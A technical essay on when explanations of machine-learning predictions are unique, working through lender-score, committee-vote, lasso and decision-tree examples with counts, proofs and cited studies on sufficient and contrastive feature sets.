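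Even if the lender knows the formula, some error remains because it has to estimate the means from data. If the contribution of savings has a standard deviation of 1 among applicants and the lender estimates its mean from 10,000 of them, the standard error is 0.01, as large as the margin.

One response is to stop requiring the exact optimum. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) look for the k features with the highest SHAP values, motivated by refused credit applications. For the lender's score, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution, because the feature adds the same amount whichever others are present. When all contributions are positive, their problem is therefore the lender's problem with at most k features allowed.

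Kariyappa and colleagues accept any k features whose SHAP values are at most ε below the k-th highest. Their procedure puts a confidence interval around each estimate and picks the k features that currently rank highest. It stops when the highest upper limit outside this set exceeds the lowest lower limit inside it by no more than ε. It therefore doesn't need to refine the estimates for features that are clearly in or clearly out, and the improved methods needed about a fifth as many samples on average across common credit datasets. Part of this reduction comes from no longer requiring a unique answer. At ε = 0.05, {income, guarantor's income} and {income, savings} are both acceptable. At ε = 0, an exact tie could keep the procedure sampling indefinitely.

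It is hard to say how often real predictions have margins this narrow. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests methods that keep sampling until the highest ranks are statistically secure. On the BRCA dataset, one method with a limit of 50,000 samples stabilised the top two features for fewer than the 30 test inputs an experiment needed, so the experiment used training inputs instead.

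*φ-Table* (2025), by contrast, found that SHAP rankings were already stable at small sample sizes. It compared rankings based on 50, 100 or 300 observations with a reference ranking based on up to 600, and the selected features changed little. But these rankings average importance over many predictions, so they can be stable even if the ranking for a single applicant is not.

### Ties that small changes do not break

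Suppose the lender wants the smallest set with a gap of at most 5.1, instead of the smallest gap under a cap. No single feature qualifies, since {income} leaves out 8.99. Both {income, savings} and {income, guarantor's income} qualify, so there are two smallest sets.

This tie is much more robust than a tie between gaps, because the lender is now minimising a whole number. Each of the four contributions could change by up to 0.04 in either direction, and the same two pairs would still be the only smallest sets. Such ties therefore have positive probability even when every feature is continuous.

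Whether the smallest set is unique depends on the tolerance. Each range in the table includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Tolerance | Features in a smallest set | Number of smallest sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 to 3.99 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.99 to 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 to 4.99 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.99 to 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 7.99 | 2 | 3 |
| 7.99 to 8.99 | 2 | 4 |
| 8.99 to 9.99 | 1 | 1 |

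As the tolerance loosens, the number of smallest sets grows until an even smaller set qualifies and the count returns to one. {Income, savings} is the only smallest set for tolerances from 4.99 up to 5, a range exactly as wide as its margin under the cap.

Turning the score into a label has a similar effect. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above the baseline, and each feature's contribution can fall to −4.2 but no lower. With income and savings fixed, the score is at least 9 − 8.4 = 0.6 above the baseline. With income and the guarantor's income fixed, it is at least 0.59 above. Both pairs guarantee approval, and no other pair does. Their gaps for the label are exactly zero and stay zero if the applicant's numbers change slightly.

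Decision trees produce lasting ties for a related reason. A tree's output depends only on whether each feature is above or below certain thresholds. If the features are independent, changing a kept value without crossing a threshold does not change any gap. A tie at one input therefore extends to a box of inputs around it, and a new input can fall in that box with positive probability. The argument from continuous values fails because small changes in the values no longer change the gaps.

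### Contributions that cancel

A unique optimum with a comfortable margin can still be a poor explanation. Let another applicant's contributions be c = (4, −3, 3, 1), for income, debts, savings and years in the current job. The score is 5 above the baseline. With at most two features allowed, {income, years in job} has a gap of zero, because the contributions of the omitted debts and savings cancel (−3 + 3 = 0). The next-best sets, {income} and {savings, years in job}, both have a gap of 1.

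The optimal set omits two of the three largest contributions because they happen to cancel. An applicant who receives this explanation would not learn that debts took 3 points off the score. Adding savings to the explanation would raise the gap from 0 to 3, making it worse by the lender's criterion.

The lender could instead report the features whose contributions are largest in absolute value. That would add debts or savings to the explanation, but the two tie for second place. {Income, savings} has a gap of 2 and {income, debts} has a gap of 4, so neither pair preserves the score well.

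With many features, cancellation also produces near-ties. *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003) reviews number partitioning, the task of splitting N numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. Choosing contributions to leave out so that they cancel is a closely related task. For random real numbers, the smallest possible difference between the totals is of the order of √N · 2^(−N), or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 30 numbers. The second-best split has about twice that difference on average, so the margin between the two splits is just as small. If two of the lender's gaps were that close and each draw had a standard deviation of 1, telling them apart would take more than 10¹⁶ draws.

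The best split also tends to differ a lot from the next-best splits. Moving one number to the other group upsets the balance, and restoring it takes many more moves. Two near-optimal splits therefore typically agree on no more numbers than two random splits would. If the same holds for explanations, a tiny estimation error could replace much of the reported set. A low cap on set size reduces this risk because it leaves far fewer sets to compare.

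Rounding can turn near-ties into exact ties. Mertens notes that the best split is unique when the numbers have enough digits, but that there are exponentially many perfect splits when they have too few. For random 20-bit integers (about six decimal digits), the change comes at about 22 numbers. The result that ties have probability zero assumes infinite precision, but computers store contributions with a limited number of digits.

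### Penalising size

A third way to favor small sets is to minimize the gap plus λ times the number of features. If all contributions are positive, this keeps each feature whose contribution exceeds λ. A tie requires a contribution exactly equal to λ, so the optimum is again unique for almost all values. For c = (5, 4, 3.99, 1), {income, savings} is optimal only when λ is between 3.99 and 4. Just above that range the optimum is {income}, and just below it the optimum also includes the guarantor's income.

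With mixed signs, some sets that are optimal under a cap are not optimal for any λ. Suppose a score has two features, with contributions 9 and −4. Under a cap of one feature, the best set is the first feature, with a gap of 4, compared with 5 for the empty set and 9 for the second feature. With a penalty of λ per feature, the penalized gap is 5 for the empty set, 4 + λ for the first feature and 2λ for both features. The first feature beats the empty set only if λ is below 1, and beats the pair only if λ is above 4, so it is not optimal for any λ.

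Soussen, Idier and colleagues (2014) describe this limitation for regression in *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ₀-regularized least-squares*. On a plot of the smallest error for each set size, a penalty can reach only the points on the lower convex envelope, the line a string would follow if pulled tight beneath all the points. Zhang and Li (2016) find in *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ₀ regularization and its penalty problem* that, with noisy data, the least-squares penalty version probably shares no optimal solution with the constrained version, whatever the size of the penalty. A lender who replaces a cap with a penalty may therefore get a unique set that is not the best one under the cap.

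### When a convex surrogate has one solution

Counting features makes the search hard, so many methods charge for the total size of the weights instead. The best-known example is the lasso, which fits a linear regression of y on the columns of X by minimising

½ ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ · (|β₁| + … + |β_p|)

The penalty sets many of the weights β exactly to zero, and the features with non-zero weights form the selected set. The lasso fits a model to data, whereas the lender's contributions come from a model that is already fixed. But the lasso can also help explain a complex model, by fitting a sparse linear model to that model's outputs near one input.

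*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the lasso has either exactly one solution or infinitely many. This is because the problem is convex, so every point on the line between two solutions is also a solution. All solutions give the same fitted values, but they can select different features. In an example with five observations and ten features, one algorithm selected four features and another selected only three of those four.

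The solution is unique for every y and every λ > 0 if the columns of X are in general position. Roughly, this means that no column or its negative lies on the line through two others, on the plane through three others, and so on, up to the dimension that the number of observations allows. If the entries of X have a continuous joint distribution, the columns are in general position with probability one, even when there are far more features than observations. The same is true with any differentiable, strictly convex loss in place of squared error, such as that of logistic regression.

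Tibshirani identifies discrete features and features processed after measurement as the main sources of non-uniqueness. A yes-or-no entry for a guarantor is a discrete feature, so a lender cannot assume uniqueness. For such cases he gives a method for calculating the lowest and highest value of each weight across all solutions, which identifies the features that every solution selects.

General position is a stronger condition than uniqueness requires. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the solution to be unique for every y, and an example that meets it without general position. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2018) extends the theory to penalties on combinations of weights, where the solution is unique for almost every y under an adapted version of general position.

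A unique solution to the convex problem need not match the solution to the original one. For c = (4, −3, 3, 1), let each feature take a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, so that it contributes mᵢcᵢ, and add a penalty of λ per unit of weight. For any λ below 3, the only optimum gives income a weight of 1 and savings a weight of 1/3, since 4 + 3 · 1/3 = 5 reproduces the score with the least total weight. Thresholding these weights gives {income} or {income, savings}, but the best set of at most two features is {income, years in job}.

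### Masks on a neural network

The masks for the brain scans also came from continuous weights and convex penalties, but the network's output is not a convex function of the mask. The average of two optimal masks can therefore be worse than either, so the lasso's guarantee does not apply.

A model with two features is enough to illustrate this. Suppose its output is the larger of m₁ and 0.99m₂, which a very small neural network can compute. The complete input gives an output of 1. The score to minimise is the output's distance from 1 plus a penalty of 0.1 per unit of mask weight. The mask (1, 0) is the unique optimum, with a score of 0.10, while (0, 1) scores 0.11 and their average, (½, ½), scores 0.60.

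A search that moves downhill in small steps increases whichever of the two terms is larger at the start and shrinks the other weight to zero. From a random starting mask, it ends at (0, 1) about half the time. It stops there because no small change improves that mask, and its result doesn't show that a better mask exists. The best mask for a real network may well be unique too, but checking whether a few runs agree would not prove that it is unique or that it is tied with another.

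## A majority vote, where one decision has exponentially many minimal explanations

Two sets could have exactly equal gaps under the lender's additive score only by numerical coincidence, but classifiers with yes/no features produce ties without one. If an explanation must guarantee the predicted class, a single input can have hundreds or even trillions of subset-minimal sufficient sets, and someone who receives one cannot tell that the others exist.

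### Counting the majorities

Suppose a committee replaces the lender's rule. It has n members, where n is odd, and each member votes yes or no on an application. The applicant gets the loan if more than half vote yes. The features are the votes.

If all three members vote yes, any two votes guarantee approval, but one does not. The decision therefore has three subset-minimal sufficient sets: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. With five unanimous members, any three votes are enough, giving 10 sets. With eleven, any six votes are enough, giving 462 sets, and with 101 members the number is about 2 × 10²⁹.

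All of these sets have the same size, so asking for a smallest one does not narrow the choice. No vote is indispensable either, because no member could have reversed the decision alone.

A divided committee has fewer minimal sets. A no vote never helps to guarantee approval, so every minimal set consists of yes votes only. For eleven members, the minimal sets are the groups of six among those who voted yes:

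| Yes votes to no votes | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 1 |
| 7 to 4 | 7 |
| 8 to 3 | 28 |
| 9 to 2 | 84 |
| 10 to 1 | 210 |
| 11 to 0 | 462 |

A unanimous approval has the most explanations, and a 6-to-5 approval has only one. The same holds for refusals. Eleven members can vote in 2,048 ways, and 924 of these end 6 to 5 in one direction or the other, so the minimal set is unique for 45% of inputs. The share is 75% for three members and about 16% for 101.

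Bassan, Amir and Katz use nearly the same rule to prove how many minimal explanations one decision can have. Their function outputs 1 if at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the n features are 1. For odd n this threshold is one vote below a strict majority, but a unanimous input still has the same number of minimal explanations, because there are as many ways to choose five votes from eleven as to choose six. They show that this number grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. For eleven votes, 23% of all 2¹¹ sets of features are minimal explanations of the same decision.

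### Why no classifier can do worse

A theorem proved by Emanuel Sperner in 1928 bounds this number. It states that the largest family of subsets of n items in which no subset contains another has as many members as there are ways to choose ⌊n/2⌋ of the items (n/2 rounded down). The bound applies because no minimal sufficient set of a prediction can contain a smaller sufficient set, and a unanimous vote has the maximum number of minimal sufficient sets.

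We can prove the theorem by starting with no features and adding them one at a time in random order, which produces one set of each size. All sets of size k are equally likely to appear, so each appears with probability 1 divided by the number of sets of size k. This probability is smallest for sets of middle size, because they are the most numerous. Two members of the family can never appear in the same sequence, since the later one would contain the earlier one. The members' probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so the family cannot have more members than there are sets of middle size.

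The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the ceiling also applies to features with many values, but it applies to one input at a time. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) cites functions with at least on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants, which exceeds Sperner's number when n is large. That figure counts the minimal explanations of all the inputs in one class together, so an explanation can require a feature to be yes, require it to be no, or leave it out, which allows 3ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ.

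### What the order of deletion decides

Greedy deletion, which tries to drop one feature after another from the complete input, returns just one of these sets. For five unanimous votes in the order 1 to 5, it runs as follows:

| Vote to drop | Votes that would remain | Still sufficient? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | yes | drop |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | yes | drop |
| 3 | {4, 5} | no | keep |
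| 4 | {3, 5} | no | keep |
| 5 | {3, 4} | no | keep |

The result is {3, 4, 5}. Reversing the order gives {1, 2, 3}, because the last three votes in the order always remain. Each of the ten minimal sets results from 12 of the 120 possible orders. If a program processes a data file's columns from left to right, the explanation will consist of the members whose votes happen to be in the rightmost columns.

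A single pass of deletions always ends at a minimal set because, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) explains, any sufficient set that is not minimal contains a feature that can be dropped on its own, leaving the set sufficient. Every minimal set can also be reached by some deletion order, such as one that starts with all the features outside it. Each intermediate set contains that minimal set and is therefore sufficient, and once only the minimal set is left, no further deletion succeeds.

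The procedure can return the same explanation when run forwards and backwards even if other minimal explanations exist. Suppose the columns for the loan rule are in the order savings, income, guarantor. Going forwards, the procedure drops savings, keeps income and drops the guarantor. Going backwards, it drops the guarantor, keeps income and drops savings. Both runs return {income}, although {savings, guarantor} is also minimal.

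### A test for a single minimal set

At least one sufficient set exists whenever every input has the same list of features, because the complete input is itself sufficient. This can fail for text or graphs, where one input can be part of another. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of "great", a positive review that is also part of the negative review "not great". They found such conflicts in the labels of nine out of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text. Where an input has several explanations, they assume that the explanation method picks one.

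With a fixed list of features, the following three statements about a prediction are equivalent:

1. The prediction has exactly one subset-minimal sufficient set.
2. Whenever two sets are sufficient, the features they have in common are also sufficient.
3. The indispensable features are sufficient by themselves.

If M is the only minimal set, every sufficient set contains it. The intersection of two sufficient sets then also contains M, so it is sufficient too, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed, as *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) points out. This proves the second statement. If the second statement holds, intersecting all the sufficient sets one after another leaves a sufficient set. That set contains exactly the indispensable features, so the third statement follows. And if the indispensable features are sufficient,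 they are the only minimal set, because every other sufficient set contains them and at least one more feature.

The loan rule fails the second condition for the approved applicant because {income} and {savings, guarantor} have no feature in common, and the empty set does not guarantee approval.

For yes/no features, the third statement gives a practical test, because a feature is indispensable exactly when changing it alone changes the class. We can flip each feature of the input by itself, collect those whose flip changes the class, and then check once whether the collected features are sufficient. If they are, they form the only minimal set; otherwise, there are at least two minimal sets.

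| Rule | Input | Flips that change the class | Are these features sufficient? | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority of three | (1,1,1) | none | no | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| majority of three | (1,1,0) | 1 and 2 | yes | {1, 2} |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | (1,1,1) | 1, 2 and 3 | yes | {1, 2, 3} |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | (0,0,1) | none | no | {1}, {2} |
| x₂ if x₁ = 1, otherwise x₃ | (1,1,1) | 2 | no | {1, 2}, {2, 3} |
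| x₂ if x₁ = 1, otherwise x₃ | (1,0,1) | 1 and 2 | yes | {1, 2} |

An AND has a single explanation when all of its conditions hold. When several fail, each failure is enough to explain the negative outcome on its own. The rule in the last two rows comes from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). At (1,1,1) the second feature is indispensable, but the explanation still needs either the first or the third, so an indispensable feature does not make the explanation unique. Changing the second feature from 1 to 0 leaves a single minimal set.

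The flips take n + 1 evaluations of the model, counting the original prediction. The final check takes linear time for a decision tree, but it is coNP-complete for random forests and neural networks, so every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. Greedy deletion makes n such checks and this test makes one, so finding out that the minimal set is unique, and obtaining it, can take less work than finding a minimal set by deletion. For features with more than two values, the flips have to cover every alternative value, and for continuous features a solver has to search the whole range.

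In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) suggest a graded version of the same idea. They compare a minimal sufficient set with the indispensable features and with all the features that occur in at least one minimal set. If it differs little from both, no other minimal set can be very different, so it represents the rest well. If it contains only the indispensable features, it is the only minimal set.

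### How contrastive sets reveal a second explanation

Ignatiev and others proved a duality in 2020 that lets one work out a prediction's minimal sufficient sets from its minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes each kind as the minimal hitting sets of the other, where a hitting set includes at least one member of every set in a collection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults in systems.

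This holds because a set S is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot change the class. So if S is sufficient, no contrastive set lies entirely outside S, and S therefore shares a feature with every contrastive set. Conversely, if S shares a feature with every contrastive set, the features outside S do not form a contrastive set, so S is sufficient.

With the loan rule's features numbered as before, the approved applicant's minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2, 3}. A set that hits both must contain income and either savings or the guarantor, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set that hits both of these pairs must contain either income or both savings and the guarantor, which gives {1} and {2, 3} again.

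The minimal sufficient set is therefore unique exactly when every minimal contrastive set has one member. If {1, 2} is the only minimal sufficient set, either feature alone hits it, so the minimal contrastive sets are {1} and {2}. Conversely, if every minimal contrastive set is a single feature, the only minimal set that hits them all consists of exactly those features. In the test above, the flips find the single-feature contrastive sets, and the final check shows whether there are any other minimal ones.

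A failed check provides a way to construct two different explanations. The check fails when some input agrees with the original on all the indispensable features but belongs to the other class. The features on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive set, which can be shrunk until it is minimal. The minimal set has at least two members, a and b, because a single member would be indispensable, and the two inputs agree on every indispensable feature. Greedy deletion on the original input can begin by deleting every member of this minimal set except a. These deletions succeed because the set is minimal, so the deleted features are not enough to change the class. After that, a has to stay, since without it the whole contrastive set would be missing. The resulting explanation includes a but not b. A second run that keeps b instead of a gives an explanation that includes b but not a.

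For the loan rule, the contrastive pair {income, savings} yields the minimal sufficient set {income} if we hold income fixed and let savings vary, and {savings, guarantor} if we do the reverse. Each member of a minimal contrastive set leads to a different minimal sufficient set in this way, so a prediction has at least as many minimal sufficient sets as its largest minimal contrastive set has members.

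The true number can be much larger, and the two counts can differ greatly. Suppose a lender has ten requirements and accepts either of two documents for each. An applicant who submits all twenty documents has ten minimal contrastive sets, one pair per requirement, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. There can also be far more contrastive sets than sufficient sets. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) uses a rule that outputs 1 if the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. The loan rule is the case n = 1 and p = 2. When every feature is 1, there are two disjoint minimal sufficient sets and n · p minimal contrastive pairs. With 50 features in each group, there are 2,500 contrastive pairs but still only two minimal sufficient sets. These two sets also tie for smallest, and adding one feature to either group would break the tie.

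### Counts in trained trees and forests

In a decision tree, each leaf of the opposite class gives one candidate contrastive set, made up of the features on its path for which the input has a different value. The minimal candidates are the minimal contrastive sets. A prediction therefore never has more minimal contrastive sets than the tree has leaves, while the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially. Suppose a tree for the loan rule tests income, then savings, then the guarantor. It refuses at two leaves, one for low income and low savings, and the other for low income, high savings and no guarantor. The approved applicant differs from the first in income and savings and from the second in income and guarantor, which are the two pairs found above.

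Audemard and colleagues measured both numbers. They trained ten decision trees for each of 90 public datasets, using a standard program's default settings with no depth limit. They then picked up to 100 random test inputs per tree and counted the minimal sufficient sets with a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas. This table shows six of the twelve datasets they report in detail, with medians in the last two columns.

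| Dataset | Minimal sufficient sets, median | Minimal sufficient sets, maximum | Smallest sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 16 | 444 | 2 | 13 |
| contraceptive | 20.5 | 4,272 | 2 | 21 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 | 54 |
| spambase | 15,712 | about 2.5 billion | 4 | 50 |
| mnist38 (handwritten 3s and 8s) | about 15 million | about 17 trillion | 32 | 62 |
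| lending loan | about 459 trillion | about 9 × 10³⁰ | 3 | 157 |

Requiring the smallest set removes most of the alternatives, but the median prediction in each of these datasets still has more than one smallest set. A single prediction had as many as 192 in lending loan and 3,072 in mnist38. In three of the 90 datasets, some inputs had more than 10,000, at which point the search stopped.

Minimal sufficient sets can also differ greatly from one another. Audemard and colleagues show an image of a digit with 482,185,073,664 such sets, two of which differ in many pixels. A second image has about 19 million, which together use 94 pixels, but only six of those pixels appear in every set.

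These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical model. The twelve datasets are among the largest of the 90, and trees without a depth limit tend to test many details. The recidivism trees averaged almost 14,000 nodes but were right only 63% of the time. The features are also finer than those a person would list, because the training program splits each numerical entry into yes/no conditions such as "income above 30,000" and "income above 35,000". The trees for the lending loan dataset used about 1,100 such conditions. The paper's definitions treat each condition as free to vary by itself, so two explanations can count as different even if an applicant would be told "income" in both cases.

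For lending loan, the minimal sets returned by the greedy procedure had a median of 16 features, and the median number of indispensable features was 8. These medians don't show how many predictions had a unique minimal set. The minimal set for an input is unique when its size equals the number of indispensable features for that input, so comparing the two counts input by input would give the share of predictions with a unique minimal set.

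The greedy procedure in these experiments started from the features that the tree tests on the way to its prediction, which are always sufficient, rather than from the complete input. This saves time, but it also prevents the procedure from finding any minimal set that uses other features. With the tree for the loan rule described above, the approved applicant's path contains only income, so the procedure returns {income} in any order. Another tree could compute the same rule but test savings first and then the guarantor. The same applicant's path would then contain only those two features, and the procedure would always return {savings, guarantor}. The answer looks stable in both cases, but it depends on the tree's layout, even though the two trees make identical decisions for everyone.

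Counting was usually fast. For 87 of the 90 datasets, it always finished within the limit of 100 seconds per input, and the median time was at most one second. But De Colnet and Marquis give evidence that no algorithm can list all the minimal sufficient sets of a decision tree's prediction in time polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the list. Such an algorithm could also efficiently list all minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question.

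A random forest's prediction is itself a majority vote of its trees. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three small trees that recognise a kind of orchid from four features. For an orchid with all four, the forest has two minimal sufficient sets, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Because checking sufficiency is hard for forests, the paper also proposes "majoritary reasons". These are sets of features that guarantee the votes of more than half of the trees, each considered separately, and that lose this guarantee if any feature is removed.

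The orchid has three majoritary reasons: {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. The first two each add an unnecessary feature to {1, 4}. {1, 4} is not a majoritary reason because it guarantees that at least two trees vote yes, but not which two. The easier definition therefore raises the number of explanations from two to three and excludes the shortest one. A greedy algorithm finds a majoritary reason in linear time, but its result can again depend on the order in which it deletes features.

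### When the explanation only has to be probably right

One way to get shorter explanations is to require that the class stay the same with probability at least δ, instead of with certainty. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, define this for yes/no features by filling in the missing ones with independent fair coin tosses. With three unanimous votes, keeping one of them leaves a probability of 0.75 that at least one of the other two is also yes. At δ = 0.75, the three pairs therefore give way to three tied single votes. For eleven unanimous votes, the numbers are as follows:

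| Votes kept | Probability that the majority is still yes | Sets of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.623 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.746 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 165 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 330 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 462 |
| 6 | 1 | 462 |

Lowering the threshold from certainty to 0.95 shortens the explanation by one vote but leaves 462 explanations tied for shortest. At 0.9 there are still 330. The tie disappears only at 0.5 or below, where the empty set is enough.

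A lower threshold can also create a tie. Under the loan rule, {savings} and {guarantor} tie with {income} at δ = 0.75 if each feature is yes with probability 1/2.

For other models, a slightly lower probability threshold δ makes the explanation unique. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features, all equal to 1 for the input being explained. The first feature has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the output is positive if the total is at least 1,250. Guaranteeing a positive output requires fixing the first feature and any 250 of the other 999, and there are more than 10²⁴² ways to choose them. At δ = 0.999999, fixing the first feature alone is enough. It is the only minimal set because the output is positive at most half of the time when that feature isn't fixed.

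As this example suggests, a tiny change in δ can enormously change the size of the smallest set. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who wants a 95% guarantee would accept 94.9997%. Their algorithm for linear models therefore picks the threshold at random from a narrow range around the requested one, which avoids the values that are hardest to compute with. Two runs for the same customer can return sets of different sizes, but the larger set always contains the smaller one because the algorithm adds features in a fixed order of importance.

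When the required probability δ is below 1, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient, so the order of deletion can determine whether the result is minimal. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has no debts or has a guarantor, written (NOT x₁) OR x₂. An applicant with debts and a guarantor, (1,1), gets the loan. The probability of approval is 3/4 if no features are kept, 1/2 if only the debts are kept, and 1 if only the guarantor is kept. At δ = 0.7, the empty set is sufficient but {debts} is not.

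If greedy deletion tries to remove the debts first, it drops both features and ends with the empty set. If it tries to remove the guarantor first, it has to keep the guarantor, because {debts} fails the test. It then drops the debts and ends its pass with {guarantor}, although the empty set also meets the test.

In that case a second pass would remove the guarantor, but repeated passes do not always help. Consider a rule with four yes/no features. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the output is 1. If exactly one of them is 1, the output is x₃, and if both are 1, it is x₃ OR x₄. At the input (1,1,1,1), the probability that the output is 1 is 0.75 when keeping {1, 2}, 0.625 when keeping {1} or {2}, and 0.6875 when keeping nothing. With δ = 0.65, the procedure can reach {1, 2} and get stuck, because dropping either feature alone brings the probability below δ, although dropping both keeps it above. The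 same difficulty affects exact algorithms. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that, for decision trees, one can compute a subset-minimal set in polynomial time when δ = 1, but not for lower thresholds unless P = NP.

The flip test for uniqueness is also unreliable when δ is below 1. For the applicant with debts and a guarantor, only losing the guarantor changes the decision, and {guarantor} makes approval certain, so the test would give {guarantor} as the only minimal set. At δ = 0.7, however, the only minimal set is the empty set.

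## Sets that must work for every input, where uniqueness can be proved

A committee decision can have hundreds of minimal explanations because each of them only has to guarantee that one decision. Far fewer sets qualify if the same set must work for every possible input. Bassan, Amir and Katz call a set S globally sufficient if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for all inputs x and z

Any two inputs that agree on S then get the same class. Suppose the lender's form also records whether the applicant applied online, which the loan rule ignores. The set {income, savings, guarantor} is then globally sufficient, and none of the three features can be left out. Income determines the decision for an applicant with no savings and no guarantor. Among applicants with a low income, savings determine the decision for those with a guarantor, and having a guarantor determines it for those with savings.

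Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that every classifier has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient set. If the classifier puts all inputs in the same class, that set is empty.

### The mixed input

The theorem follows once we know that the features shared by two global sufficient sets are themselves globally sufficient. Let S and T be global sufficient sets, and let x and y be any two inputs that agree on S ∩ T. We need to show that x and y get the same class. Build a mixed input m that takes its values on S from x and all its other values from y, and compare it with each of them:

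1. m agrees with x on S. Since S is globally sufficient, f(m) = f(x).
2. m agrees with y on T. The features of T outside S have y's values by construction, and the features in both sets have x's values, which are the same as y's. Since T is globally sufficient, f(m) = f(y).

So f(x) = f(y), and S ∩ T is globally sufficient. If S and T were two different minimal sets, their intersection would be a sufficient proper subset of at least one of them, which contradicts minimality.

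If S and T share no features, any two inputs agree on the empty set S ∩ T, so all inputs get the same class. So if a classifier outputs both classes, any two of its global sufficient sets overlap. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove this separately, by contradiction, but the central step of their proof uses the same mixed input.

The argument works for continuous features and any number of classes, but only if sufficiency requires the prediction to stay exactly the same. Suppose a score is x₁ + x₂, where both features are 0 or 1, and a set counts as sufficient if varying the other features changes the score by at most 1. Then {1} and {2} are both globally sufficient, but the empty set is not, because varying both features can change the score by 2. The proof fails here because each of its two steps allows a change of 1, so together they allow a change of 2.

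When a sufficient set must preserve the prediction exactly, the unique minimal set is contained in every other global sufficient set, so it is also the only one of the smallest size. Greedy deletion finds it regardless of the order in which it tries the features. Bassan, Amir and Katz also show that a feature belongs to this set exactly when it is indispensable to the prediction for at least one input. All other features are redundant for every input, and no minimal explanation of any single prediction includes them.

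Bassan, Huang and Katz criticize the earlier result because most trained models use nearly all their features for some input, so the unique set contains nearly all of them. For the eleven-member committee, the set contains all eleven votes, and for the loan rule, all three conditions. An applicant who receives this set learns that applying online doesn't affect the decision, but not whether her income or her savings secured the loan.

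### When two features always agree

The proof evaluates the classifier at the mixed input, so that input must be possible. Full support guarantees this, and uniqueness can fail without it.

Suppose the lender approves anyone with a high income, and the form records both monthly and annual income as high (1) or low (0). The two entries always agree, so the only possible inputs are (1,1) and (0,0). Either entry determines the decision, so {monthly income} and {annual income} are both minimal global sufficient sets. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set is not sufficient. The proof does not apply to x = (1,1) and y = (0,0) because it needs the mixed input (1,0), and no applicant can have a high monthly income and a low annual income.

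One can restore uniqueness by testing the model on (1,0) anyway. If its formula uses only the monthly entry, {monthly income} becomes the only minimal set. But this result depends on the formula's output for an applicant who cannot exist. No experiment on real applicants could distinguish this formula from one that uses the annual entry instead.

The minimal globally sufficient set can still be unique when some combinations of feature values are impossible. Under the original loan rule, the unique set contains all three features if every combination is possible. If we again suppose that everyone with high savings also has a high income, nobody can qualify through savings and a guarantor without also qualifying through income, so {income} is globally sufficient. It is also the only minimal set, because two applicants without high savings can differ in income alone and get different decisions.

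### Why the proof fails for a single applicant

The applicant who meets all three conditions of the loan rule has two minimal explanations, {income} and {savings, guarantor}, even under full support. The uniqueness proof fails at its second step for this applicant. Let x be the applicant, (1,1,1), and let y be (0,0,0). Taking income from x and the rest from y gives (1,0,0), which the rule approves because an income value of 1 guarantees approval. This mixed input and y agree on savings and guarantor, but both values are 0, and {savings, guarantor} guarantees approval only when both are 1. The two inputs therefore don't have to be in the same class. They would have to be if {savings, guarantor} were a global sufficient set, which must determine the decision for all of its values, but a sufficient set for one input only has to determine it for that input's values.

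Contrastive sets show the same difference. The previous section showed that an explanation of one prediction is unique exactly when every minimal contrastive set has a single member. For (1,1,1), the minimal contrastive sets are pairs, such as {income, savings}. Suppose we change this pair one feature at a time. Lowering income gives (0,1,1), which the rule still approves, and then lowering savings leads to a refusal, so savings alone is contrastive for (0,1,1). In the same way, every larger contrastive set contains a feature that is contrastive alone for some input, because the class has to change at one of the steps.

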